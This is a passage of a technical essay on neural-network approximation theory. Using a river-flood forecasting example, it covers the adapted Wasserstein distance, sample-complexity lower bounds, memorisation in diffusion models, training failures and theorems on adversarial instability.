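Ordinary $W_1$ doesn't detect the difference because it pairs complete paths. It matches A's path $(0,+1)$ with $(+\delta,+1)$ and $(0,-1)$ with $(-\delta,-1)$, so the second value of A's path determines the first value of the path it is matched with. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues write that this "almost seems like cheating". The adapted Wasserstein distance excludes pairings that use later values to choose earlier ones.

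Let $X$ be a path from one law and $Y$ a path from the other, each with $T$ values. A joint law $\pi$ of the two is bicausal if, for every $t$,

$$\pi(Y_1,\dots,Y_t\mid X_1,\dots,X_T)=\pi(Y_1,\dots,Y_t\mid X_1,\dots,X_t),$$

and if the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. Once the past of $X$ is known, its future gives no further information about $Y$ up to time $t$. The adapted distance is the lowest average cost over bicausal pairings:

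$$\mathcal{AW}_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\ \text{bicausal}}\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_{t=1}^{T}|X_t-Y_t|.$$

*Designing Universal Causal Deep Learning Models* (Acciaio, Kratsios and Pammer, 2022) uses this form. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues measure the cost slightly differently so that it also works in continuous time, and they credit the underlying idea to Pflug and Pichler's nested distance.

With two steps, we pair the first values and add the distance between them to the $W_1$ distance between the conditional laws of the second values. For A and B, the first values are $\delta$ apart. Given the first value, A's second value is $\pm1$ with equal probability and B's is certain, so the conditional laws are 1 apart. Hence $\mathcal{AW}_1=1+\delta$, which approaches 1 as $\delta$ shrinks to 0. The adapted distance also limits the error in the value of the bet, because the expected gain under the best rule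 is the average absolute value of the second value's conditional mean, and conditional means differ by no more than the $W_1$ distance between the conditional laws.

Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues prove much more general results of this kind. In one, a trader maximises expected utility and never holds more than $k$ units. If the utility function does not grow too fast, the highest expected utility the trader can achieve changes by at most a constant times the adapted distance between the two models. In another, a trader has sold a contract whose payoff is $L$-Lipschitz in the price path, and has a strategy that always covers the payoff under one model. Under a second model, some adjusted strategy leaves an average uncovered loss of at most $6(k+L)\,\mathcal{AW}_1$. The limit on holdings is essential because, without it, a trader can turn an arbitrarily small difference between models into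 an arbitrarily large gain.

One-step theorems are more useful here than theorems about entire paths. If the river is at level $x$ today and the model is at level $y$, tomorrow's levels can be paired in the best way for $P_x$ and $Q_y$, and the same can be done every day. This pairing never uses the future, so it is bicausal, and the average gap on each day obeys the accumulation bound. Summing the daily bounds for $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ m gives an adapted distance of at most 64 m over 50 days, or an average of about 1.3 m per day. This guarantee is loose, but it shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and carries over to decisions.

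It also shows where process B violates the one-step bound. If A is the true process and its transition is Lipschitz, the true law after a first value of $\delta$ is still nearly a fair $\pm1$, while process B puts all the probability at $+1$, an error of almost 1. If B is the true process instead, its transition has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\delta$, and the accumulation bound is useless.

### Universality for laws of time series

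Kratsios asked whether repeated use of a one-step approximation could reproduce a process whose next step depends on its entire past. Acciaio and colleagues prove universality for such processes in the adapted distance. Their basic model resembles his mixture of fixed laws, but each law is over paths covering the next few steps. Given any Hölder map from a compact set of inputs to such path laws, and any tolerance, some model of this kind approximates the map within that tolerance at every input.

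Building the fixed laws directly from sampled paths would repeat the fault of process B. If the first value varies continuously, every sampled path has its own first value, which reveals the rest of the path however many paths are sampled. Acciaio and colleagues therefore adopt a known remedy, rounding every value to the centre of a grid cell so that many paths share a beginning and then diverge.

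This requires many paths. For one gauge and $T$ steps, their rule sets the cell width to $q^{-1/(T+1)}$ for $q$ paths, on a scale from 0 to 1. A width of 0.05 requires 8,000 paths for two days and 26 billion for a week. *Approximating Itô Processes in Adapted Wasserstein Distance with Finite Support Laws* (2026) addresses the question in continuous time. It gives upper and lower bounds for finite collections of paths, and a negative result for the strict form of the adapted distance.

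The main theorem of Acciaio and colleagues is about causal maps, which turn a sequence of observations into a sequence of forecasts, each based only on the observations so far. In one of their examples, the map forecasts the joint law of the next two values of a process with Gaussian noise. If a finite stretch of the past nearly determines each forecast, some model is accurate to within a given tolerance at every time in a chosen window and for every observed path in a compact set. Beyond the window, the error bound no longer shrinks with the tolerance.

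The paper's model can change its weights from one time step to the next, using a second network that computes the new weights from the old ones. The paper describes this second network as small, but its formula makes the network's hidden layers at least four times as wide as the number of weights being updated. For 50,000 weights, the second network would have about 60 billion connections if its layers are fully connected. A model of a river whose behaviour does not change over time does not need these updates.

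This theorem takes observed paths as inputs, so each day's forecast starts from real measurements. It does not cover a model that runs for 50 days on its own output, and that case again requires the accumulation bound.

Other recent universality theorems for time series use ordinary distances between paths. *Universal Time Series Generation with Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Berndt, Farjallah and colleagues, 2026) proves universality in $W_\infty$ for generators that turn a random input path into an output path without looking ahead. $W_\infty$ is the smallest distance $d$ for which some transport plan moves no path by more than $d$ at any time. This is a much stronger guarantee than $W_1$ for a single day. A $W_\infty$ error of 0.05 m changes the probability of topping the wall by at most 2.5 percentage points, compared with 22 for the same error in $W_1$.

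However, processes A and B are also only $\delta$ apart in $W_\infty$. The random input may already contain the sign of the second value at the first step. The true generator does not use this sign until the second step, while the approximating generator uses it to shift the first value by a millimetre. Neither generator looks ahead, but someone who sees only the outputs can learn far more about the second value from the approximating generator's first output than from the true generator's.

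Berndt and colleagues also show that universality depends on the architecture. Their test case is a sequence of zeros and ones in which a one is always followed by a zero. If the random inputs are all ones, the correct output is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A model with two state variables that influence each other can come arbitrarily close. If each of $d$ state variables evolves separately, the model cannot get closer than ½ once the sequence has $d+2$ values. Its output is a sum of $d$ exponentials and a constant, which can't switch back and forth often enough.

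*From Distributions to Stochastic Processes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proves the most general of these results. It shows that networks can approximate every continuous map from the law of one process to the law of another, uniformly over a compact family of input laws. For example, such a map might take the law of random forces on an oscillator to the law of its motion. The paper gives no network size. It measures error in ordinary $W_2$ between path laws, and A and B are $\delta$ apart in that distance too.

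A $W_2$ bound is adequate for questions chosen in advance, such as the average water level over a month. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues predict the distribution of the time at which a random process first reaches a threshold. A flood office could use the same approach to predict the day the water first tops the wall, without needing the distribution of the whole path.

The theorem does not establish whether the approximation preserves the value of decisions made along the way, and the construction in the proof gives reason to doubt that it does. The proof builds each output law from a fixed, finite set of paths, each a finite sum of basis functions. If those functions are sines and cosines, even a short opening stretch of a path determines the rest, so an observer would soon know the approximation's entire future even if the real process is unpredictable.

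## How much data the promised accuracy would take

An approximation theorem treats the target as known, but a forecaster has only a record of past days, which many different targets could have produced. This limits every method, neural or not, because none can use the record to determine which of those targets produced it.

### Exact measurements

An easier problem than the river's is to learn only the mean level $g$ from records that give its exact value at each day's measurements, with no randomness. The cube has room for 100,000 of the tents used earlier to bound the network size, each 0.05 m high and 0.1 wide. With fewer than 100,000 records, at least one tent contains no record. The records are then the same whether $g$ has an upward or a downward tent there, so any method returns the same answer in both cases and is off by at least 0.05 m in one of them.

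About 100,000 records are also enough if there is one at the centre of each tent's cell, because $g$ changes by at most 0.05 m between the centre and the edge. Collecting them at one record a day would take 274 years, and the forecaster would have to choose the inputs. If the inputs arrive uniformly at random, it takes about 1.2 million days on average for every cell to have at least one record.

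A ReLU network with about 50 weights can compute any one of these tents exactly, since it needs only a few absolute values and maxima. A target $g$ that is very easy to approximate can therefore still take 100,000 records to find, even if we know that a small network computes it.

### The theory-to-practice gap

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, turned this observation into a general theorem. They consider all functions on $[0,1]^d$ that networks approximate at a given rate $\alpha$. A function $f$ belongs to the class if, for every $n$, some ReLU network with at most $n$ nonzero weights satisfies

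$$|f(x)-f_n(x)|\le n^{-\alpha}\quad\text{for all }x.$$

With $\alpha=2$, for instance, 100 weights give an error of at most 0.0001. The class also limits the depth of the networks and the size of their weights.

Suppose a method receives $N$ exact values $f(x_1),\dots,f(x_N)$ and can return any function. It may choose the points at random and use unlimited computing time. We want the largest exponent $\beta$ for which some method guarantees an error of at most a constant times $N^{-\beta}$ for every $f$ in the class. If $n$ samples were enough to determine $n$ weights, we would expect $\beta=\alpha$.

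Polynomials come close to this ideal. Functions with $\alpha$ bounded derivatives are, roughly, those that polynomials of degree $n$ approximate to within $n^{-\alpha}$. Such a polynomial has about $n^d$ coefficients, and about $n^d$ samples are enough to reach the same accuracy, so the error falls with exponent $\alpha/d$ in both the number of coefficients and the number of samples.

For networks, the two exponents differ greatly. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that the best $\beta$ for the uniform error is at most $1/d$, however large $\alpha$ is, and is zero if the depth is unlimited. For the root-mean-square error, their upper bound on $\beta$ is $3/2$. The difference between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is called the theory-to-practice gap, a name Adcock and Dexter had already given to the same effect in experiments.

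Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, sharpened the second bound. They measure the error in $L^p$, which means averaging its $p$-th power over the cube and taking the $p$-th root. With weights of size at most 1 and a maximum depth of $L\ge3$ layers, the exponent satisfies

$$\beta\le\frac1p+\frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\lfloor L/2\rfloor}\le\frac1p+\frac1d.$$

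With five inputs, the root-mean-square error ($p=2$) can therefore fall no faster than $N^{-0.7}$, and the uniform error ($p=\infty$) no faster than $N^{-0.2}$. In the long run, halving the root-mean-square error takes at least 2.7 times as many samples, and halving the uniform error takes at least 32 times as many. With a hundred inputs, these minimum factors rise to 3.9 and about $10^{30}$.

The proof uses a function that is zero except on one narrow spike, which may contain none of the $N$ sample points. Cubes that extend a distance $r=\tfrac14N^{-1/d}$ in every direction from the sample points together cover at most $N(2r)^d=2^{-d}$ of the volume, which is no more than half. A spike of half-width $r$ centered at a random point therefore has at least an even chance of missing every sample. If it does, every sampled value is zero, and the method returns the same function whether the spike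 points up or down. Its error, averaged over the two cases, is at least the height of the spike.

How tall can the spike be? Every two layers of a network can multiply a slope by about $n$, by copying a value to $n$ units and adding the results. A network with $n$ weights and $L$ layers can thus reach slopes of order $n^{\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$. If the height is $n^{-\alpha}$, the spike belongs to the class, because smaller networks can approximate it by zero and larger ones can compute it exactly. Its half-width is the height divided by the slope, or $n^{-\alpha-\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$. Setting this equal to $N^{-1/d}$ gives a height of

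$$N^{-\frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\lfloor L/2\rfloor}},$$

up to constants. For large $\alpha$ this approaches $N^{-1/d}$, the height of a tent with slope 1. For very deep networks it hardly falls at all. The term $1/p$ comes from the spike's volume, which is about $1/N$ and so multiplies the $L^p$ error by $N^{-1/p}$.

These rates leave out constants. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) gives explicit sample counts. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the target is computed exactly by some ReLU network with four layers, at most 15 units wide and with weights of at most 2. Such a network has fewer than 600 weights. With five inputs, the paper's bound implies that guaranteeing a uniform error of 0.05 still takes at least 55 billion exact samples, even if the method chooses each point based on earlier answers. The figure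 is this high mostly because the network could compute targets far steeper than the river. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, it falls back to 100,000 by the tent argument.

For a small root-mean-square error, by contrast, the number of samples grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Berner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network trained on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest was 0.19, or 68 times the average.

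Grohs and Voigtlaender write that their findings "disqualify deep learning based methods" for problems that need high uniform accuracy, at least if all one knows is that networks approximate the target well. Their bound applies to every method on this class of targets, so switching from networks to polynomials would not help. Further knowledge about the target would help if a method can use it. Grohs and colleagues expect the gap to remain if the targets must also be Lipschitz, but leave this question open. Their proof also covers only ReLU networks and samples of the target's values or derivatives at single points. Samples that carry information about the target over a whole region might do better.

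### When the input is a curve

A flood model might take the whole curve of last month's rainfall as its input instead of five numbers. Such a map from functions to outputs is called an operator, and DeepONets and Fourier neural operators are networks designed to learn operators. Grohs and colleagues show that the gap also exists for both. The exponent in $L^p$ is at most $1/p$. For the uniform error over a compact, convex, infinite-dimensional set of input functions, the exponent is zero, so no method can guarantee an error of at most $CN^{-\beta}$ from $N$ samples for any positive $\beta$, even if networks approximate every operator in the class at a fast rate.

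The argument reduces this to the case already proved. For any $d$, the class contains operators that first convert the curve into $d$ numbers and then apply a $d$-dimensional function with a hidden spike. The exponent is therefore at most $1/p+1/d$ for every $d$, and letting $d$ grow lowers this bound to $1/p$. A uniform guarantee is at least as hard as one in $L^p$ for every $p$, so its exponent cannot be positive.

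Here too, restricting the class of operators can improve the rate. Grohs and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for Fourier neural operators with error measured in $L^2$, a power-law rate in the number of weights does imply one in the number of samples. Power-law rates also exist for holomorphic operators, which are extremely smooth.

### One level a day

The real record is much less informative than exact values of $g$, because for each set of measurements it holds only one level, drawn from a law with a spread of 1 m. *Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss* (Park, Moon and Kim, October 2026) determines how fast any method can learn conditional laws from such data. A minimax rate is the best guarantee that any method can give for the worst target in a class. Here the class contains all laws that meet the Hölder condition with a given exponent $\beta$,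 and the error is the $W_1$ distance averaged over the inputs that occur. The same limit applies to generators and to methods that estimate the law directly.

The rate comes from balancing two errors. We can divide the cube into cells of side $h$ and treat all days in a cell as draws from the same distribution.

- Pooling different inputs causes an error of about $h$, because the law shifts by up to that much within a cell when $\beta=1$.
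- A cell holds about $nh^5$ of the $n$ days. A single law estimated from $m$ levels has an error of order $1/\sqrt m$, which here is $(nh^5)^{-1/2}$.

The two are equal when $h=n^{-1/7}$, and Park and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For the river, $h=0.05$ gives $20^5=3.2$ million cells. Each cell needs $20^2=400$ observations, since 400 levels drawn from the two-humped sluice-gate law are enough to estimate that law to about 0.05 m. The total is $20^7=1.28$ billion observations, or 3.5 million years of daily data.

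This calculation sets the constants to one and allows 0.05 m for each of the two errors. Keeping their sum to 0.05 m would take 128 times as many observations, because halving the error at this rate multiplies the number needed by $2^7$. Daily records also provide less information than the theorem assumes, because it requires independent observations and consecutive days on a river are similar. A 30-year record has about 11,000 days, which makes $n^{-1/7}$ 0.26 m, and a 100-year record reduces it only to 0.22 m. No method that relies on the Lipschitz condition alone can achieve the promised 0.05 m with records of these lengths.

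More outputs require more data. For $D>2$ outputs and laws without further restrictions, the rate is $n^{-1/(D+5)}$, so ten gauges would need $20^{15}$ observations, about $3\times10^{19}$. If the law has a density with smoothness $\tau$, meaning roughly $\tau$ bounded derivatives, the rate improves to $n^{-1/(7+(D-2)/(\tau+1))}$. With $\tau=3$, ten gauges would need $20^9$ observations, or 512 billion. A smoother density lowers this number further, but never below $20^7$. For one or two gauges, smoothness in the density does not improve the rate.

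### Inputs that the record lacks

Park and colleagues make no assumption about how often each input occurs. Some may be so rare that the record misses them. An input with probability $1/n$ is absent from $n$ independent observations with probability

$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^n\approx e^{-1}\approx 37\%.$$

A combination of snowmelt and rain with a daily chance of 1 in 11,000 occurs about once in 30 years. A 30-year record has a 37% chance of not containing it and a 37% chance of containing it exactly once. If the combination occurs once in a hundred years, the record has a 74% chance of not containing it.

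The Lipschitz condition gives only limited help with a missing input. If the nearest observed input is 0.3 away, the law at the missing input may be 0.3 m above or below the neighbouring law. The data are the same in both cases, so every method is off by at least 0.3 m in one of them, but this adds only $0.3/11{,}000$ m, about 0.03 mm, to the average error.

For this reason the rare input does not affect the rate for the average $W_1$ error, where its contribution of order $1/n$ is much smaller than $n^{-1/7}$. It shows up when the measure of error penalises large errors more heavily. If one averages the $\kappa$-th power of the $W_1$ distance, the best achievable value is of order

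$$\max\big(n^{-\kappa/7},\,n^{-1}\big).$$

For the river, the second term outweighs ordinary estimation error across all the cells only when $\kappa$ exceeds 7. This threshold falls with fewer inputs, to 3 for a single input.

Park and colleagues simulated the single-input case with up to 32,768 observations and one input of probability $1/n$. The average fourth power of the error fell more slowly than it did with evenly spread inputs. At the largest sample size, most of this error for one of their estimators came from runs in which the rare input appeared, but only a few times. One observed level is little evidence about an entire distribution, so a single past example of a dangerous combination should not reassure a flood office.

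The $1/n$ term disappears if every region of the cube has at least a fixed fraction of the probability it would have under a uniform distribution. The river's measurements probably don't meet this condition, because all five are rarely high at once.

### A generator that replays its data

A simple method attains the best rate for the river. To forecast tomorrow's level, it finds the past days whose measurements lie in the same cell as today's, picks one at random, and returns the next day's level. Its forecast law is the empirical distribution of these next-day levels, which gives each equal probability. Park and colleagues show that the empirical distribution attains the best rate for estimating unrestricted laws with any number of outputs. With one or two outputs, it also attains the best rate for smooth densities.

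A model can therefore have nearly the smallest possible $W_1$ error while only repeating its data. This gives a reasonable forecast of tomorrow's river level, but the forecast can never include a level above the highest on record for similar days. Suppose a cell holds 400 past levels, as in the calculation above, and the river exceeds a dangerous level on one in a thousand such days. In 67% of such cells, no stored level is that high, so the model assigns zero probability to exceeding the dangerous level.

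Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, prove that a diffusion model can end up in the same place. Such a model learns the score, the direction in which the density of noisy data rises fastest, and follows it as it removes the noise. When the model is flexible enough, the score that minimises the training loss exactly has an explicit formula. At noise time $t$ and position $x$ it is

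$$s(t,x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i(t,x)\,\frac{e^{-t}y_i-x}{1-e^{-2t}},$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the training examples and $w_i$ is the probability that $x$ is a noisy version of $y_i$ and not of another example. Each term pulls $x$ towards one example. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to a single example, and the sample moves to it.

Li and colleagues prove that with enough data this score is close to the true score, so by standard theorems the model's output is close to the true distribution, apart from a little blur. They also prove that the output is just the training examples with Gaussian blur, and that if the process runs to the end, the blur vanishes and exact copies remain. Both results hold because a blurred copy of a large sample is close to the distribution it came from, so a small distance between distributions does not rule out copying.

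The paper's illustration with small photographs, in which the generated images are blurred copies of the originals, is less conclusive than the theorem. For bounded data with $d$ dimensions, the number of examples that the theorem requires grows exponentially in $d$. These photographs have 3,072 dimensions, so no realistic collection is large enough for the theorem to guarantee that the copies are close to the true distribution. A river model with one output requires far fewer examples, and it can easily replay its training data and still be accurate.

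Copying training data is harmless in a forecast of ordinary days, but it defeats the purpose of a model meant to generate new flood scenarios, and it can expose private data. In practice, networks often don't reach the exact minimum of the training loss, and Li and colleagues cite experiments in which diffusion models produced new samples when they failed to memorise their training data.

### What further assumptions save

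Like the lower bounds on network size, these bounds describe the worst target in a large class, and a forecaster who knows more about the river may need far less data. Berner and colleagues list classes where the number of samples needed roughly matches the number of parameters. For example, $m$ exact samples determine a polynomial in one variable of degree below $m$, and similar results hold for polynomials in many variables with few nonzero terms. For smooth functions, *Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations* (2025) describes how an ordinary least-squares fit with $D$ coefficients can be nearly optimal with about $D\log D$ exact samples at random points.

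The number of days of data needed to learn the mean from noisy levels is easy to estimate. If a formula has $p$ coefficients and the levels scatter by 1 m, a least-squares fit to $n$ days has a root-mean-square error of about $\sqrt{p/n}$ metres. An error of 0.05 m therefore requires 400 days per coefficient. The grid has one coefficient per cell, which gives the earlier figure of 1.28 billion days. If the mean has $s$ bounded derivatives, fitting a polynomial of degree $s-1$ in each cell allows larger cells, with a side of $0.05^{1/s}$.

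| What the forecaster knows | Coefficients | Days of data | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant 1, five inputs | 3.2 million | 1.28 billion | 3.5 million |
| Two bounded derivatives | 10,700 | 4.3 million | 12,000 |
| Five bounded derivatives | 2,520 | 1 million | 2,800 |
| Lipschitz, inputs on a known surface | 400 | 160,000 | 440 |
| Lipschitz, inputs on a known curve | 20 | 8,000 | 22 |
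| Mean linear in the five measurements | 6 | 2,400 | 7 |

The figures set the remaining constants to one. The figures for the Lipschitz cases also apply to the whole law, because pooling the levels in each cell needs the same 400 days per cell. Smoothness reduces the data needed by a factor of up to about 1,300, but thousands of years of data are still needed. Five derivatives reduce the data less than the exponent alone would, because each cell again needs 126 coefficients. Low-dimensional inputs reduce it much more, because if the inputs lie on a surface, only about 400 cells ever contain a day.

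At 400 days per coefficient, a 30-year record is enough for about 27 coefficients. This limits how complicated the relation between measurements and levels can be, not how many weights the network can have. A network with 50,000 weights could still reach 0.05 m on such a record if the relation is simple enough and training favours simple relations.

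## Whether training finds the network that the theorem promises

Training has to find a network's weights from data alone. It starts from random weights, computes a loss (a measure of how badly the network fits the data), changes every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting network may look nothing like the one in an approximation proof. Zhao remarks that without a theory of this search, the existence of a good predictor may be computationally irrelevant.

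### Smooth functions that trained networks get wrong

Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, tested how well training works on functions with strong approximation guarantees. They knew each target exactly, so they could measure the true error. Each method received the target's exact values at up to about 1,000 random points. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with 1 to 20 hidden layers using Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They repeated every test with 20 sets of points and, for targets with eight inputs, measured the error on 1.86 million further points.

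The comparison method was compressed sensing, which writes the target as a weighted sum of about 3,000 fixed polynomials. It looks for coefficients that fit the data while keeping a weighted sum of their absolute values small. It can work with fewer data points than coefficients if a few of the polynomials are enough to approximate the target.

One target with eight inputs was

$$f(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\cos x_1+\dots+\cos x_8}{64}\Big).$$

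Compressed sensing recovered the function to nearly eight digits, while no network got beyond three. Three digits is worse than it sounds because the function only varies between 0.88 and 0.93. The best constant approximation already has a relative error of about 0.6%, which is only six times the 0.1% error that three digits corresponds to.

The stopping rule is part of the explanation. In single precision, training stopped once the mean squared error on the data fell below $5\times10^{-7}$, a typical misfit of 0.0007. But Adcock and Dexter also trained some networks in double precision with a limit of $5\times10^{-16}$, a misfit of about $2\times10^{-8}$, and typically still got no more than four digits of accuracy. Those networks could fit the data almost perfectly and still be wrong between the data points, where some of the largest networks had visible spikes.

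The comparison favours polynomials because the target is extremely smooth. On a rougher function of eight inputs, compressed sensing had an error of about 0.02, and the best networks' error was about five times smaller. On a function that jumps from 0 to 1 across a slanted plane, the polynomial method failed to converge in two or more dimensions, and the networks reached at most two digits of accuracy.

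The jump shows especially clearly how training can fail to reach the theorem's network. A ReLU network with two hidden layers and five nonzero weights can approximate the jump to a root-mean-square error of about $\sqrt\varepsilon$, but it needs weights of size $1/\varepsilon$. An error of 0.001 therefore requires weights of about a million. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than the current learning rate in one step. In Adcock and Dexter's schedule of 50,000 passes through the data, with one step per pass, the learning rates add up to about 7, so a weight would usually move by no more than about 7 in total. Deeper networks can produce steep slopes by multiplying moderate weights, but the training runs did not find accurate networks of that kind either.

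Four years later, Adcock, Dexter and Moraga got better results on diffusion and fluid flow equations in *Optimal deep learning of holomorphic operators between Banach spaces* (2024). Smoother activation functions generally outperformed ReLU, and the error of the best networks fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. The size of the gap therefore depends on the architecture as well as the target.

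### Training problems with a guaranteed solution

Adcock and Dexter also proved what they call a practical existence theorem. It supplies an architecture and a loss function, together with an error bound for any network that minimises the loss. The hidden layers have fixed weights, chosen so that they compute the polynomials $\Psi_1,\dots,\Psi_n$ of compressed sensing almost exactly. Training adjusts only the output weights $c_j$, so the network is

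$$\Phi(x)\approx\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_j\Psi_j(x),$$

and the loss is its root-mean-square misfit on the data plus a weighted sum of the $|c_j|$. This loss is convex in the $c_j$, which means that it has no valleys other than the lowest one, and standard solvers can find the minimum.

The theorem requires exact data at $m$ uniformly random points and a holomorphic target, one that extends to a differentiable function of complex inputs. With high probability over the choice of points, the uniform error is then at most $C\exp(-\gamma s^{1/d})$, where $s$ grows roughly like $\sqrt m$. For five inputs the exponent grows like $m^{1/10}$, so doubling the number of correct digits takes about $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as much data, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem does not apply if the target has a kink, such as one caused by a dam starting to spill.

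The guarantee requires fixing the network's hidden layers, which removes most of what people want from a neural network. The resulting network is compressed sensing in another form, and Adcock and Dexter say it would be no more accurate than compressed sensing. It would also fail on the slanted jump, which ordinary trained networks could learn at least roughly.

In later versions, the rate does not depend on the number of inputs. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for functions of infinitely many inputs, provided that the target depends less and less on the later ones. The error falls like $(m/\log^4m)^{1/2-1/p}$, where $p$ is smaller when this dependence fades faster, and no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The survey also points to extensions to autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct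 data, and to networks that solve differential equations.

The logarithms matter at realistic sample sizes. With $m = 10{,}000$ examples, $\log^4 m$ is about 7,200, so $m/\log^4 m$ is only 1.4. With a million examples it is 27. These theorems describe how the error falls as $m$ becomes large, and with constants set to one they guarantee very little at the experiments' sample sizes.

The 2024 theorem by Adcock and colleagues on operators also has a separate term for each source of error. Stopping training within $\tau^2$ of the minimum loss adds only about $\tau$ to the average error, so the theorem tolerates unfinished training. Noise in the data adds its root-mean-square size. That term does not shrink with more data, because the theorem allows arbitrary noise, including errors that are all in the same direction. River levels scatter by about 1 m around their mean, so the bound is at least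 about 1 m however long the record is. The theorem therefore suits a network trained to imitate an accurate simulator much better than one trained on river measurements.

### When all the layers are trained

Adcock and colleagues also consider ordinary fully connected networks, where training can change every weight. If the network is wide and deep enough, infinitely many minimisers of the loss meet the same error bound. Many of these lie far apart, and small changes to their weights do little harm. This result guarantees that a good network exists among the best fits to the data, whereas universal approximation guarantees only that one exists somewhere in the whole family. But the theorem does not establish whether other minimisers are bad, or whether training finds a good one.

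Bad minimisers are easy to construct for ReLU networks. If a network fits the training data perfectly, adding a tent function that is nonzero only between training inputs leaves the training loss unchanged but can make the error arbitrarily large.

Gradient descent may also miss the best fit. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) concerns the failure of these methods to converge to the lowest achievable error in deep networks. One cause can be seen in networks with ReLU units. A unit in the second hidden layer receives only nonnegative numbers, so if all its weights and its constant start out negative, it outputs 0 for every input and its gradient is zero. If this happens to a whole layer, the network gives the same output for every input, and training cannot change that. With random signs and three units per layer, the probability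 is $2^{-12}$, or one in 4,096. With 100 units per layer it is $2^{-10{,}100}$, which is negligible. This failure means that training is not certain to succeed, but it is little evidence of how well wide networks train.

Proofs that gradient descent works usually simplify the training. According to *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks* (2026), early proofs relied on the convex output layer or on "lazy" training, in which the weights of a very wide network hardly move. The network then behaves like a weighted sum of functions fixed at the start. Barron's lower bound for fixed basis functions applies to such sums, so these proofs cannot establish the rates that make neural networks attractive in high dimensions. More recent work shows that training can do better.

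### Accurate on the data, unstable nearby

A network may fit both its training data and its test data and still give the wrong answer after a tiny change to an input. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, prove that for some yes-or-no problems this is unavoidable with an architecture of fixed size, although a stable and accurate network exists. Their targets look only at the first measurement $x_1$:

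$$f_a(x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } a/x_1 \text{, rounded up, is odd,}\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $a$ between ½ and 1. This divides the cube into stripes that get narrower as $x_1$ approaches 0. For $a=1$ the boundaries are at ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

Each example lies inside a stripe, and its second measurement $x_2$ is 0 in the "no" stripes and a tiny number $\delta$ in the "yes" stripes, so a network that computes $x_2/\delta$ is right every time. Lowering the second measurement of the "yes" examples by $\delta$ puts all the examples on one line, with answers that alternate from stripe to stripe. A ReLU network of fixed size can only switch its answer a limited number of times along a line, so with enough stripes it must get some of these examples wrong. If it was right about all the original examples, its mistakes are among those that moved, and a change of size $\delta$ has reversed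 its answer.

The full theorem fixes a target of this kind with at least two inputs, and a size $\varepsilon$ for the change. It then asserts that there are distributions of data with the following property. Let the hidden layers have widths $N_1,\dots,N_{L-1}$, and let the training and test examples together number at least

$$C\max\Big\{p^{-3},\ \big[q\,(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}\Big\}.$$

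With probability above $1-p$, three things hold:

- Some network of this architecture minimises the training cost and classifies every training and test example correctly.
- For every network of this architecture, there are at least $q$ examples that it gets wrong after one common shift, smaller than $\varepsilon$ and affecting at most two measurements.
- A network of another size classifies all the examples correctly and keeps its answers in a small cube around each of them.

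The second statement covers every network of the architecture, so no change to the training method can help, including adversarial training, which trains on perturbed examples. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that standard deep learning offers no remedy.

That conclusion holds only if the architecture stays fixed while the data grow. Suppose a river model has 50,000 weights in two hidden layers of 220 units. If $q$ and the constant are both one, the theorem starts to apply at about 11 million examples, or 30,000 years of daily records. With the same number of weights in ten layers of 74 units, the threshold is about $10^{28}$ examples. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a network chosen to be large enough for the data at hand. Training might still pick up the giveaway in the second measurement, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

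The guarantee for the stable network is also weaker than the word "stable" suggests. The theorem guarantees correct answers only within a distance of order $n^{-4}$ of the examples, where $n$ is at least the larger of the two example counts. For ten million examples, that distance is at most about $10^{-28}$, far smaller than any instrument can measure.

The targets also differ from the river, whose law changes too slowly to alternate between clearly different outcomes in ever narrower stripes. The answer to whether the mean level exceeds 4 m could alternate like that, but only where the mean is very close to 4 m, and a wrong answer there does almost no harm. The theorem's mechanism does carry over to the river. If the gauge that recorded most past floods read a millimetre high, a network could learn to predict floods from that millimetre instead of from the weather, and it would do well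 on every test that uses the same gauge.

### Networks that no algorithm can compute

The second theorem of Bastounis and colleagues concerns whether an algorithm can compute the best fit at all. It uses the same kind of target and requires at least $3(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)$ training examples, which is about 147,000 for the two layers of 220 units. It also requires that a low value of the cost function guarantee outputs close to the correct answers. The algorithm may use random numbers and unlimited time, and it may request the data to any finite number of digits, but it never receives the exact values.

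For every such algorithm and every $p<\tfrac12$, there are training sets for which a cost-minimising network exists, but the algorithm has a probability above $p$ of computing that network's outputs on the training data with an error of roughly ¼ or more. So no such algorithm is guaranteed to succeed with probability above ½ on every training set.

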